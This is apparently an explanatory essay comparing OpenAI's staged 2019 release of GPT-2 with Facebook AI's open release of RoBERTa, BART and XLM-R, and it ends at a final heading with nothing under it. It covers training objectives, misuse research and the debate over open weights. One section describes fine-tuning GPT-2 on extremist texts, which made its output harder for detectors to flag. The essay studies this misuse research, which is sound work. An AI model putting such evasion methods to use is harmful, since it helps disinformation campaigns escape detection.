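# Facebook AI's open release of RoBERTa, BART and XLM-R during the 2019 debate over GPT-2

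## Models that read and models that write

In 2019, OpenAI and Facebook AI released large language models in very different ways. A language model is a program that uses a large amount of earlier text to compute which words are likely to go together. OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced its text generator GPT-2 in February. Because it feared misuse, it released the model to the public in four versions of increasing size over nine months. Facebook AI, the AI organisation of the company that is now Meta, put complete trained versions of three models online in the second half of the year. Two of them, RoBERTa and XLM-R, read text, meaning that they turn a passage into numbers that other software can use to sort or search it. GPT-2 writes text, while Facebook's third model, BART, reads one text and writes another.

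Reading and writing are technically different skills, whether or not anyone in 2019 thought reading was the safer one. The difference comes mostly from the task researchers use to train each model.

### Tokens and weights

Language models work on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, while a rarer one is split into several. For example, "flightless" may become "flight" and "less". *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the GPT-2 paper, describes a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens built by byte-pair encoding, which starts from small units and repeatedly merges pairs that often appear next to each other. The smallest units were the 256 possible bytes of computer text, so GPT-2 can process any string, including misspellings and foreign scripts. Facebook's researchers adopted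 the same scheme for RoBERTa and BART, so RoBERTa, which reads text, splits it into tokens the same way as GPT-2, which writes it.

Each model turns input tokens into probabilities through a very long calculation. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers in that calculation that training adjusts. All the models here use the transformer, a network design from 2017 in which the representation of each token draws on the representations of other tokens. Since the design was public, the weights were the scarce part. The largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion weights, and anyone who has the file containing them and a short program to run it has the model.

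Training has two stages. In pretraining, researchers start from random weights, run the model over a huge body of unlabelled text, and adjust every weight a little at each step so that the correct tokens become more probable. In fine-tuning, someone trains the pretrained model further, for a short while, on a small set of examples for one task, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative".

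Pretraining takes far more computation than fine-tuning. In *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and colleagues pretrained their larger model for four days on 16 Cloud TPUs, Google's specialised machines for this work, passing about forty times over 3.3 billion words. Each of their fine-tuning results takes at most an hour on one such machine, or a few hours on an ordinary graphics processor, so pretraining took at least 1,500 times as much TPU time. A laboratory that publishes pretrained weights therefore spares anyone who downloads them most of the computation, and they can choose what to fine-tune the model for. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), its announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI described fine-tuning the model on Amazon reviews so that it would write new reviews with a chosen star rating.

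### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model's weights are a file that people can copy. If the publisher deletes the original from its website, downloaded copies still work. They run without any connection to the publisher, and their holders can retrain them or pass them on. A licence may forbid certain uses, but it is hard to enforce when the publisher has no list of who has the file.

Before releasing the larger versions of GPT-2 publicly, OpenAI shared them in ways that left it more control. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the agreement for research partners who received a model early. Partners could not give the model to third parties or use it commercially. They had to send an update every four weeks and submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. Either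 side could end the agreement on 30 days' written notice. OpenAI also gave some partners a secure interface for sampling from the larger models.

Such control can fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, planning to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted launch. Withholding weights at first therefore does not guarantee that they stay private, but it lets a laboratory decide later whether to publish them, a step it cannot undo.

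### Three training objectives

Left-to-right prediction is the exercise behind GPT-2. Write a text as a row of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The probability of the whole text is then the product of the probability of each token given all the earlier ones:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The equation is the product rule of probability, which holds for any sequence, linguistic or not. During pretraining, the computer adjusts the weights to make this product as large as possible for real text. (In practice it maximises the sum of the logarithms, which is equivalent.) No human has to label anything, because the next token in the text is always the right answer. The trained model can then write by computing the probabilities for the next token, drawing a token from them, adding it to the text, and repeating.

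The drawback is that each token's representation can depend only on the text to its left. In "the bank was steep and muddy", the representation of "bank" takes no account of "steep", although that word shows which kind of bank it is. Simply letting the network use both sides would not work. Devlin and his colleagues point out that in a multi-layer network each word would then indirectly "see itself", and predicting it would be trivial.

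Their way out was masked language modelling: hide some of the tokens and train the model to fill them in from the words on both sides. They picked 15% of the tokens at random. For "my dog is hairy", with "hairy" as the pick, the training software puts a blank in its place 80% of the time, a random word such as "apple" 10% of the time, and leaves "hairy" alone the remaining 10%. The odd mixture is there because blanks never occur in the texts that people later give the model, and the researchers wanted to soften that mismatch. If c is the altered copy of the text, the objective is

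log p(hidden tokens | c) ≈ sum of log p(xₜ | c) over all hidden positions t

The sign in the middle is "approximately equal" because adding up the terms in this way treats the hidden tokens as independent of one another, given the visible ones, as Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) stress in *XLNet*. The model predicts each blank without taking account of what went into the others.

A third exercise, denoising, combines the two. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, damage a text (by blanking out or shuffling parts of it, for instance) and train a model to write out the original in full, from left to right:

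log p(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c) over all positions t

The equality here is again exact. BART's encoder processes the damaged copy c in both directions at once, and its decoder then produces the original one token at a time, using the encoder's output and the tokens already in place. Lewis and colleagues mention an extreme case that shows how the formulas are related. If the damage destroys all information about the text, c contributes nothing, and BART does plain left-to-right prediction. For a practical task, the user gives the encoder an undamaged text, such as a news article, and fine-tunes the whole model to produce something else from it, such as a summary.

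### New Angeles

Masked models write badly because they assume that the missing words are independent of one another. Suppose that in the training text "I flew to" is followed by "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half, and that each of these four words is one token. Given "I flew to" and two blanks, a masked model that has learned this perfectly gives "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each for the first blank, and "York" and "Angeles" one half each for the second. Both predictions are correct, but drawing a word for each blank separately will produce "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time.

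| Result | Left to right | Two independent blanks |
|---|---|---|
| New York | ½ × 1 = ½ | ½ × ½ = ¼ |
| Los Angeles | ½ × 1 = ½ | ½ × ½ = ¼ |
| New Angeles | ½ × 0 = 0 | ½ × ½ = ¼ |
| Los York | ½ × 0 = 0 | ½ × ½ = ¼ |

Half of the results are places that do not exist. The left-to-right model avoids this because it conditions its second prediction on the first, so after "New" it gives "Angeles" a probability of zero.

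Filling each blank with its most likely word, instead of drawing at random, also fails. Suppose the destination is Los Angeles 45% of the time, New York 30% and New Orleans 25%. The most likely first word is "New", at 55%, and the most likely second word is "Angeles", at 45%, so this method produces "New Angeles" every time. This example has only two blanks, while a paragraph has a hundred or more. The user would also have to fix the number of blanks in advance, and choosing two would rule out a one-word answer like "Paris".

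In the first figure of their paper, which compares BERT, GPT (the predecessor of GPT-2) and BART, Lewis and colleagues write that BERT "cannot easily be used for generation" because it predicts missing tokens independently. A user can still generate text by having the model fill one blank at a time, feeding each result back in before the next. Researchers did later try to write with masked models, although these models were not trained to work this way.

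Left-to-right models are at a disadvantage in reading tasks. To compare training methods fairly, the BART researchers trained models of similar size on the same books and Wikipedia text. On SQuAD, where a model has to mark the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question, the masked model scored 90.0 out of 100 and the left-to-right model 76.7. For writing, the researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to what a human wrote. The masked model did worse, scoring 24.77 against the left-to-right model's 21.40 on long answers to open questions, and 7.87 against 7.00 on one-sentence news summaries.

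Devlin and colleagues had found a similar gap on SQuAD, 87.9 against 77.8. But in the same experiment, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same accuracy at judging whether a film review was favourable, 92.6% and 92.1%. So a left-to-right model can read well for some purposes, and it falls behind mainly where the answer depends on later words. GPT-2 itself scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a document, without training on the test's examples. That score matched or beat three of the four older systems that had used such examples.

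"Models that read" and "models that write" therefore describe what the training makes easy, rather than two different kinds of machine. Devlin and colleagues note that the smaller BERT and the original GPT have nearly identical networks, apart from which tokens each position can draw on.

### BERT, the open model that came first

Facebook AI built RoBERTa to improve on BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers), which researchers at Google published in October 2018. BERT came in two sizes, with 110 million and 340 million weights. It was pretrained to fill in blanks and to predict whether one passage followed another in the source or came from somewhere else. Developers adapt it to a task by adding a single output layer and fine-tuning. Used this way, BERT set new records on eleven language tasks. It scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of tests of language understanding,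 compared with 72.8 for OpenAI's GPT.

Google released BERT's code and pretrained weights publicly. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Google did the same with XLNet in June 2019. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) presented the first of Facebook's three models in *RoBERTa*, which they described as a replication study of BERT's pretraining. They also released their models and code. By then, publishing everything at once was established practice in this line of research.

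OpenAI withheld the second-smallest GPT-2 until May 2019, although it is about as large as the larger BERT, which had been public since 2018. Size alone therefore does not explain why one laboratory published its model and another held its model back.

### The releases of 2019 in order

The GPT-2 sizes below are the ones Solaiman and colleagues gave in November. The February paper lists the same four models with 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million weights.

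- 14 February: OpenAI announces GPT-2 and releases the smallest version, with 124 million weights.
- May: OpenAI releases the version with 355 million weights.
- July: Facebook AI publishes RoBERTa.
- August: OpenAI releases the version with 774 million weights.
- October: Facebook AI publishes its paper on BART.
- 5 November: OpenAI releases the largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, an event that The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported the same day.
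- November: Facebook AI publishes XLM-R.

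## OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-2 in stages

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published a technical paper along with the smallest of the four models and a short program for generating text with it. It withheld the three larger models, the training code and the dataset of 8 million web pages. OpenAI said it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or faked posts on social media, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). People already did all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that a text generator would make it cheaper.

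The full GPT-2 model wrote a reasonable sample about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit. It could do badly on technical subjects, and OpenAI's researchers saw it describe fires burning under water. A spammer could still use the model by discarding the bad samples, and fine-tuning gives more control over what it writes.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it, but expected that withholding the weights would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to do about such systems.

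### From withholding to staging

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months, and did not commit to releasing the larger models. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a revision of its stance. In OpenAI's November report, Solaiman and colleagues presented the February release as the first stage of a staged process. The models did come out in stages, but OpenAI had not announced this plan in February.

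| Month in 2019 | Weights in the model | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and sampling program |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, template for a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detector |

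OpenAI released about 250,000 sample texts for each model and sampling setting, which let outsiders study the output of the models it was withholding.

### The argument

OpenAI reasoned that larger models tend to write coherent text more reliably, so a person needs fewer attempts to get something usable and misuse takes less work. In May 2019 it judged the 355-million-parameter model riskier than the smallest one and much less risky than the largest. If that is right, releasing the models from smallest to largest exposes the public to the smaller risks first.

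Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers can watch how people use the models already out, and the findings can inform the decision on the next one. The gaps also give researchers time to work on countermeasures and the public time to get used to trusting online text a little less.

OpenAI also believed in May that many groups could already train a model like the 355-million-parameter version, in which case keeping that version private would protect very little.

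Staged release assumes that evidence from small models helps predict the risks of larger ones, which is doubtful. If spammers tried the 355-million-parameter model, found most of its output useless and gave up, observers would record no misuse. That would be reassuring about that model, but it would be almost no evidence about the 1.5-billion-parameter one, which might be the first that spammers find useful. Monitoring small models works if harm grows gradually with size, but it works badly if harm begins only above a certain size, because observers would see little warning before a model that large was released.

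OpenAI had a partial answer to this, since it could let outsiders test the large models before it released them.

### The partners and their contracts

Four institutions studied GPT-2 during the staged release. Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written disinformation. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism looked at how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether statistical detection still works after someone fine-tunes the model.

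Besides banning sharing and commercial use, OpenAI's published template agreement allowed a partner to publish only with OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse on safety grounds alone. It also left the partner's liability unlimited while keeping OpenAI's small. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that each contract took extensive negotiation, that every additional partner raised the chance of a leak, and that private sharing could put researchers with little computing power at a further disadvantage.

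Some of the evidence on whether to release GPT-2 came from people who worked for OpenAI, the organisation making the decision, which raises a question about its independence. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) disclose in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, their paper on the Cornell surveys, that OpenAI gave them early access under a non-disclosure agreement and that Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI. Brundage was also an author of OpenAI's own report. Sarah Kreps paid for the work from her own research funds, and the data are public, so others can check the results.

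### Who would misuse it

OpenAI sorted possible attackers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier consists of people with few resources, who may be politically motivated or just curious. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, which Microsoft took down after users fed it offensive phrases and it began posting offensive messages itself. The middle tier consists of people who can program and are willing to build a malicious product, such as a spam tool. The top tier consists of "advanced persistent threats", a security term for skilled, well-funded groups with a long-term agenda, often backed by a state.

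OpenAI looked for signs that people were misusing GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It treated public discussion as an early sign of private work. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which it attributed to the press coverage in February, and this had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. Later OpenAI saw discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no accompanying code or documentation. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

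Reading forums misses most state-backed groups because they don't post there. Solaiman and colleagues considered these groups the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and the hardest to observe. They also mentioned, in one sentence without details, that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. A government with good engineers could also train its own generator. They expected staged release to affect mainly actors in the low and middle tiers.

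So the delay mainly held back people OpenAI had found, through its monitoring, to be a less immediate danger than it first thought. This seems to me the most serious problem with the policy, at least if its purpose was to prevent disinformation by states.

This problem is smaller if the staged release was meant to keep the tools away from amateurs. Solaiman and colleagues compared GPT-2 with LOIC, a program that let people with no technical skill help knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. They expected someone to eventually build an equally easy public service for producing text in bulk. They called this a substantial threat but could not say when it would arrive.

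### Would readers believe it?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch, a group he founded, imagined a disinformation campaign in which a person writes the false opening of a news story and GPT-2 writes the rest. To simulate this, they gave the public 355-million-parameter model the first two paragraphs of a real *New York Times* article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. They had it write 20 continuations and kept the three most convincing. About 500 people then read the opening followed by either one of those three continuations or the rest of the real story, according to *Not Your Father's Bots*, Al Majalla's reprint of their *Foreign Affairs* article.

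The real article seemed credible to 83% of its readers, the most convincing machine-written text to 72%, and the least convincing to 58%. Roughly a quarter of the people who saw the real article said they would share it on social media, and a similar proportion said the same of the least convincing machine-written text.

*All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) prints the chosen texts in its appendix, and they are not good. In one, a real congressman chairs a "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee", which does not exist. Another gives DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father.

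In its August post OpenAI quoted the 72% and the 83%. The November report gives about 66% for chosen samples from the 355-million-parameter model and about 75% for chosen samples from the two larger ones, which was statistically similar to the result for the real article. The two sets of figures don't necessarily conflict, because the 72% was for the best of three texts, and 66% is about the average one would expect from texts that ranged from 58% to 72%. The numbers are also rough. Each text in the first round had about 125 readers, so chance alone could move a percentage by seven or eight points either way. The researchers also did not give all the models openings of the same length, which makes the comparison between model sizes less reliable.

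Choosing the best samples by hand also hides how often a model fails, so Kreps and McCain removed human selection from a second study in October. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated it from 1 to 4 for believability, accuracy and clarity. The researchers added the three ratings, which gave a sum between 3 and 12, and rescaled it to run from 1 to 10. If the rescaling was even, it subtracted 2 from the sum, so adding 2 to a score and dividing by 3 gives the average rating.

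| Model | Credibility (1 to 10) | Average answer (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | 2.69 |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 2.91 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 2.97 |

The 355-million-parameter model did significantly worse than the other two, whose difference from each other could have been due to chance. The largest model did get more perfect scores, 19 out of 200 against 14. Quadrupling the model's size raised the average answer by a little over a quarter of a point.

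Even a credible article may not change anyone's mind. Kreps and colleagues found that reading the machine-written texts did little to change people's views on policy. Kreps and McCain warn against taking too much comfort from this in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*. They say Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake accounts during the 2016 American election, was trying to entrench existing opinions rather than change them. A campaign may also aim to produce so much noise that people stop listening to the news. These points are reasonable, but a survey in which each person reads one story cannot test them.

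### Training GPT-2 on extremist texts

The Middlebury researchers asked whether an extremist group could teach GPT-2 its ideology. They assembled four collections of text: manifestos by white supremacist killers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist writing that included 22 issues of one magazine, and Marxist-Leninist works from Lenin to Peru's Shining Path. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection and had each copy complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. They used the last sentence of each output as the next prompt until they had four passages, which they joined into one long sample. They produced about 50 of these samples per ideology.

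The copies quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and software that grouped the outputs by topic largely separated them by ideology. In one lapse, the white supremacist copy produced a passage attacking Christianity, apparently because one of the manifestos sets out such arguments to refute them.

Fine-tuning also made the texts harder to detect. Grover, a text generator from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that can also detect machine-written text, flagged a far smaller share of the fine-tuned samples than of ordinary GPT-2 text. But it hardly ever flagged human writing, so the Middlebury team thought that even one or two flagged posts in a hundred would be grounds for suspecting a network of accounts.

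This demonstrated what is possible. The researchers measured whether the outputs used the right words, but had not yet asked anyone whether the texts were convincing. The demonstration still bears directly on the release of weights, because a person who can only request samples through OpenAI's interface cannot fine-tune the model.

### Why the last model came out

In November OpenAI released the largest model, citing the Cornell scores among its reasons. People found its text only slightly more credible than text from the 774-million-parameter model, which was already public, so releasing it seemed to add little risk. OpenAI had also seen many useful applications, including tools for completing code and correcting grammar, and no clear misuse.

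The comparison with the previous model is fair but limited. A laboratory that always compares its next model with its last can take many small steps without asking whether their combined effect was wise. In the Cornell data, the larger step was from 355 to 774 million weights. OpenAI had taken that step in August, before the automated comparison in October.

OpenAI was also still working on how to detect GPT-2's output. In August it wrote that a usable detector would probably have to be right at least 99.9% of the time. By November it had built one on Facebook's RoBERTa that was right about 95% of the time, which it said was not accurate enough for the detector to be used alone.

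The strongest argument against withholding GPT-2 was that other people could build the same model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions, and motivated people could reproduce the rest. Since OpenAI had published the description on the first day, that reasoning already applied in February, though with less force.

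Although others had released larger language models after August, OpenAI wrote that it kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release. The delay in those last months probably helped that experiment more than it improved safety.

### What nine months changed

Nobody can say how much misuse a full release in February 2019 would have caused, because OpenAI didn't release the full model then. The absence of visible misuse fits equally well with the view that the delay worked, that GPT-2 was never dangerous, or that dangerous users hid what they were doing.

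There is some evidence on one of OpenAI's hopes, that the public would learn to be suspicious of text online. In October, after eight months of headlines about a machine that writes fake news, Kreps and McCain asked their readers why they did or didn't find the stories credible. Many complained that they could not follow the logic, and some suspected fake news, but none suggested that the writer might not be human. The answers show no sign that people had adapted, though this is weak evidence because the researchers had not asked about machines directly.

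The delay led to research by teams at Cornell and Middlebury, which relied on OpenAI sharing the withheld models with them. Their work provided data and examples for fears that had been speculative in February. It is less clear whether the research needed the delay. Kreps and McCain used the version that anyone could download for their first survey, and one critic interviewed by MIT Technology Review argued that withholding the model mostly slowed down work on countermeasures.

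Publication habits may have changed more. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recalled the GPT-2 debate as the year's most attention-grabbing discussion in AI governance. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report, found that developers closed or limited access to language models more often after GPT-2's staged release than before it. GPT-2 may not have caused this, since the later models were more powerful and companies also withhold models to protect their business.

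### The misuse that came later

OpenAI released GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, only as a hosted service. Researchers cited in Route Fifty's *Report Highlights How AI Could Amplify Future Disinformation Campaigns* (2021) judged that foreign governments such as China's and Russia's could easily deploy a similar system for disinformation, and that training one from scratch would be harder but almost certainly possible.

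Stanford's institute for human-centred AI summarised an experiment that tested whether propaganda written by GPT-3 could persuade people (Stanford HAI, 2024). The researchers gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the main point of a human-written propaganda article and had it write three new articles on each topic. They discarded those that were much longer or shorter than the human-written ones, then compared how persuasive the two sets were. They concluded that foreign actors could generate persuasive propaganda this way.

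Evidence of actual misuse came in May 2024, when OpenAI announced that it had shut down five covert influence operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had been using its models for tasks such as writing comments and articles. OpenAI saw no sign that the models had meaningfully increased the campaigns' audiences, and it has reported more cases since. The misuse it predicted in 2019 therefore happened about five years later, with models that were far stronger than GPT-2 and whose weights OpenAI had never published.

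The known cases do not show that published weights are harmless, or which kind of release does more damage, because they come disproportionately from hosted models. OpenAI could find these operations because they had accounts with OpenAI. A group that runs a downloaded model on its own computers has no account to close, and its posts seldom reveal which model wrote them. Spam written with a downloaded model is also hard to trace.

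Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, who later moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision in 2024. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him as saying that a person can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. Willison adds that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for around $20. In a passage reproduced in *gpt2 five years on*, Clark says he would now rather argue for a few policy measures that are good in any future than bet on one "very confident risk model".

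## The case for open release, and what Facebook's researchers said

Reactions to OpenAI's February announcement depended largely on profession. CSET recalled that many machine-learning researchers suspected a bid for press coverage and thought the secrecy damaged academic openness. People working on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision as a first step towards rules for publishing risky research, even if GPT-2 was not especially risky. Facebook's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, responded with a joke about babies. People outside both companies made the fuller arguments for release.

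### Was GPT-2 dangerous at all?

Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, argued at length for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. He found contradictions in OpenAI's showpiece, a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. One sentence implies that the unicorns have a single horn, and the next gives them four. The prompt presents them as a new discovery, but in GPT-2's continuation scientists have puzzled over them for two centuries. Zhang also thought the prompt made the model look better than it was, because nonsense fits in well with talking unicorns. In his view, a malicious person could not have used any of OpenAI's samples directly. He later weakened this part of his case with a correction. Alec Radford, the first author of the GPT-2 paper, had pointed out that Zhang linked to the wrong page of unselected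 samples, and the correction said the right ones were much closer in quality to the selected stories.

Zhang's main argument, which does not depend on the quality of the samples, is that deceptive technologies do less harm when people know about them. He contrasted them with destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons. Knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect anyone from fallout, but a person who knows that photographs can be faked is harder to fool. Stalin had rivals erased from photographs after executing them, at a time when few people knew this was possible. Photoshop later let even schoolchildren alter photographs, but Zhang argued that it did little harm because everyone knows about it. He therefore wanted as many people as possible to know what text generators can do. OpenAI's blog would reach only specialists, whereas things that other people built with an open model might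 reach everyone else.

This assumes that people learn quickly to suspect a machine, and Kreps and McCain saw no sign of that in their October survey.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied to Zhang in the same magazine, The Gradient, with *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He worried most about astroturfing, or faking popular support. When the American communications regulator was deciding whether to end its net neutrality rules, somebody flooded it with fake comments in favour of ending them. The comments were recognisable as fake because they were nearly identical. GPT-2 could make every comment different, and since such comments need only be a few sentences long, it would hardly matter that the model becomes incoherent over a page.

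Zelikman did not think Photoshop was a good comparison, because pictures online usually support a claim already made in words, and people communicate almost everything in words. He also doubted that people could adapt without serious drawbacks. If websites verified every user, he argued, anonymity would end, and if people listened only to accounts their friends vouch for, this would formalise echo chambers and make open forums unworkable.

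He disputed the claim that GPT-2 was only a small improvement by citing LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage. GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity on it from 99 to 8.6, while people score between 1 and 2. A perplexity of 8.6 means that GPT-2 was roughly as uncertain as someone choosing among nine equally likely words. The gain was much smaller on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, where perplexity fell from 18.3 to 17.48, although the older model had trained specifically on that collection and GPT-2 had not.

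Other critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, called the partial release a fearmongering stunt, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI had shown the full model to selected journalists before the announcement. In a post that The Next Web reproduced, Matt Gardner complained that no researcher he knew of had seen it. Ryan Lowe described the suspicion that OpenAI wanted publicity in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), but he also thought there were legitimate reasons not to release a perfect text generator without considering the consequences.

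Jack Clark replied that OpenAI wanted to start this conversation, including about who should assess such risks and how. His colleagues Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage said they were not confident that people would use the model for more good than harm. The critics wanted OpenAI to show that GPT-2 was dangerous before withholding it, while OpenAI wanted some assurance that it was safe before releasing it. Neither side had the evidence the other asked for, so they argued largely over who had the burden of proof.

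### Who goes without

Anima Anandkumar, Nvidia's director of machine-learning research, argued that withholding a model hurts students and academics in marginalised communities, who have the least access to computing power and could not build it themselves. She argued that it would not stop attackers, who could still read the paper and copy the method.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, estimated the cost of copying GPT-2 in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). OpenAI had trained the first GPT on eight graphics processors for a month. The largest GPT-2 has about ten times as many weights, so Howard assumed that it needed ten times as much computation. A server with eight processors rented for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost about $50,000 for a month. He doubled this to about $100,000 to allow for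 trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy the equipment for about $20,000.

A government trying to swing a foreign election can easily find $100,000, a sum that small laboratories often lack. Howard thought a foreign power was the most likely serious abuser. Zelikman conceded that the corporations and governments with the most to gain from a text generator were the ones able to build their own, and he wanted laws to deal with them.

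The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had published a short list of general risks without a rigorous assessment, and had let journalists use the model but not the academics who could have studied those risks. EFF did not say outright that OpenAI should have published everything, but asked it to at least give academics full access. EFF also feared that companies with commercial reasons for secrecy would now find it easier to withhold their research.

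OpenAI's partnerships partly met the request for academic access, but they covered only four institutions. Zelikman had proposed similar access, under contract, for non-profit institutions with specific research aims. Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, told Zelikman he was sad to think of the tinkerers who could have built applications or companies on GPT-2, though he still thought OpenAI had acted responsibly.

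EFF and Zhang both compared GPT-2 with Google's BERT, which was already fully public. EFF pointed out how much research BERT had made possible within half a year. Zhang thought GPT-2 was not obviously the better model. These are reasonable points about research value, but they have little bearing on OpenAI's fear of automated fake news, because BERT is poor at generating text.

### Copies and defences

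Almost everyone expected someone to reproduce GPT-2. Anandkumar thought this made withholding the model pointless, but Howard expected replication to take at least a couple of months and welcomed the time to prepare. Researchers at Brown University published a similar model in August, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2.

The argument from replication is also partly self-fulfilling, because laboratories that publish in the belief that others will do so anyway help make that belief true. In their November report, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had not known in February whether or how soon other laboratories would publish similar systems. Even afterwards, OpenAI mostly failed to find out how far other groups had got with their copies. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that laboratories talk to one another before publishing, since the effect of one release often depends on what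 others do. In October, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) also called for shared rules.

Sebastian Ruder, who writes a newsletter on language technology, argued that withholding the model stops well-meaning people from building defences. He also wrote in *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order* that researchers need the model to judge how dangerous it is. Howard went further, saying the only practical defence against machine-written disinformation was to use the same tools to find and answer it. Grover's creators made a similar case for releasing large generators. OpenAI agreed that release helps defenders, but replied that it also makes misuse possible and that no defence is perfect.

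Facebook AI's own research gives Howard some support. Anton Bakhtin, Sam Gross and colleagues built text generators and trained detectors on their output. According to Solaiman and colleagues, these detectors also worked well on generators of a similar size with similar training data, but did significantly worse when the training data differed. A defender who trains a detector on a substitute model may therefore be badly prepared for the real one. On the other hand, OpenAI's published samples gave detector builders much of what they needed without the weights, though the samples didn't show what GPT-2 would write after an attacker had fine-tuned it.

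Howard never settled on an answer, writing, "Frankly, I don't know." He was sure people would use GPT-2 maliciously and thought publishing it would make this happen sooner. He also thought withholding it would leave fewer defences and less public understanding.

### The comparison with software flaws

In February OpenAI called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Under responsible disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the company that makes it, allows time for a patch, and then publishes the details. An attack that exploits a flaw before a patch exists is called a zero-day attack. Howard used this comparison to defend the delay, saying he did not want AI researchers to treat zero-day threats as normal.

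EFF thought the comparison to responsible disclosure was useless, because responsible disclosure ends in publication and OpenAI had given no date. It also relies on a company that can fix the problem, and no company can fix people's belief in fake news. EFF also believed waiting would only increase the risk, because powerful institutions would reproduce the model while the public remained ignorant. Zhang was more willing to accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date.

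Oxford researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined the comparison in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They asked when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends partly on whether each group would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether it can use it. Publication can also attract people to work on a solution, but this helps only if an effective solution exists and can reach the people who need it.

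Publishing a software flaw often does well on these tests. Attackers may already know about the flaw, and the maker can usually write a patch and send it to millions of computers. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had borrowed conclusions from computer security that might not hold for AI.

Publishing GPT-2's weights gives a lot to a spammer who could not train such a model, but little to a state that could. It also helps defenders build better detectors, but every platform would have to use one, and even the best still made mistakes. No patch could stop readers from being fooled. EFF treated the lack of a patch as a reason to publish, but in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework it makes publication less attractive, because attackers and defenders get the knowledge at the same time and only attackers can use it immediately.

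This seems a better approach than asking whether openness is good in general. The hard part is still estimating how much harm each kind of attacker would do, and nobody had good figures for that in 2019.

### What Facebook's leaders said

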